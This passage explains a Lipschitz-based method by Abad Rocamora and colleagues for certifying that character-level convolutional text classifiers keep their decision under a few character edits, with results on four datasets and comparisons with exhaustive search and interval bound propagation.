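where the brackets mean rounding down. With a margin of 2.7 and a limit of 1, no two edits can flip the decision, so a flip needs at least three. If the division leaves no remainder, the last certified edit could still produce a tie.

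Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate the limit by multiplying three kinds of factors:

- The embedding factor is the length of the longest character embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. This covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements.
- Each convolutional layer looks at a sliding window of characters. Its factor is the sum of the norms of the weight matrices for all positions in the window, because one character appears in several windows.
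- The last layer's factor is the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

The network sums its features over all positions, so characters shifted by an insertion still contribute the same amount. The substitution score uses the actual gradient and the actual difference between two embeddings. The certificate replaces both with their worst possible values, so it can't overestimate the distance.

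In an ordinary classifier, this limit is far too large. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, a classifier with 87.2% accuracy had a limit of about 129 per edit, and the method certified none of its decisions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its factor during training, so that the limit is at most 1. This lowered the accuracy to 66.6% but let them certify 7.2% of the sentences against one edit.

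They tested the method on four datasets, using networks with a single convolutional layer. The table shows the percentage of texts that the network classified correctly, first without changes, then under a strong attack, and then with a certificate. These results use the 1-norm for the features inside the network:

| Dataset | No edits | 1 edit: attack | 1 edit: certified | 2 edits: attack | 2 edits: certified |
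|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 69.6 | 54.5 | 34.5 | 37.8 | 12.5 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB | 69.6 | 61.2 | 28.7 | 52.2 | 6.8 |

The true robust accuracy lies between the values in the attack and certificate columns. The Fake-News results come from only 50 articles. On AG News, using a different norm raised the certified shares to 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two.

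For one edit, we can find the exact answer by checking every text one edit away, because their number is limited. In the experiments, this meant checking up to 85,686 texts for an AG News article. The exact results were within 0.2 percentage points of the attack's, so the attack was almost perfect at this distance, and nearly all of the gap between the attack and the certificate came from the certificate. On AG News, the certificate covered about 63% of the decisions that were robust to one edit.

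Exhaustive search took about 15 seconds per article, while the certificate took 0.0014 seconds. Exhaustive search is impractical for two edits because there can be several billion possibilities. Interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through the network, certified more of the SST-2 and IMDB texts against one edit than the certificate did. But it also had to process every neighbouring text, and it took slightly longer than exhaustive search.

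Longer texts were easier to certify. The AG News articles with a certificate for one edit averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the others. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The network's design may also contribute. Its scores are sums over all positions, so they can grow with the length of the text, while the effect of one edit has a fixed limit.

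The method doesn't cover transformers because they have no global Lipschitz constant. A certificate would also need to bound how much one edit can change the tokeniser's output. Randomised smoothing can handle insertions and deletions without a Lipschitz constant, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.
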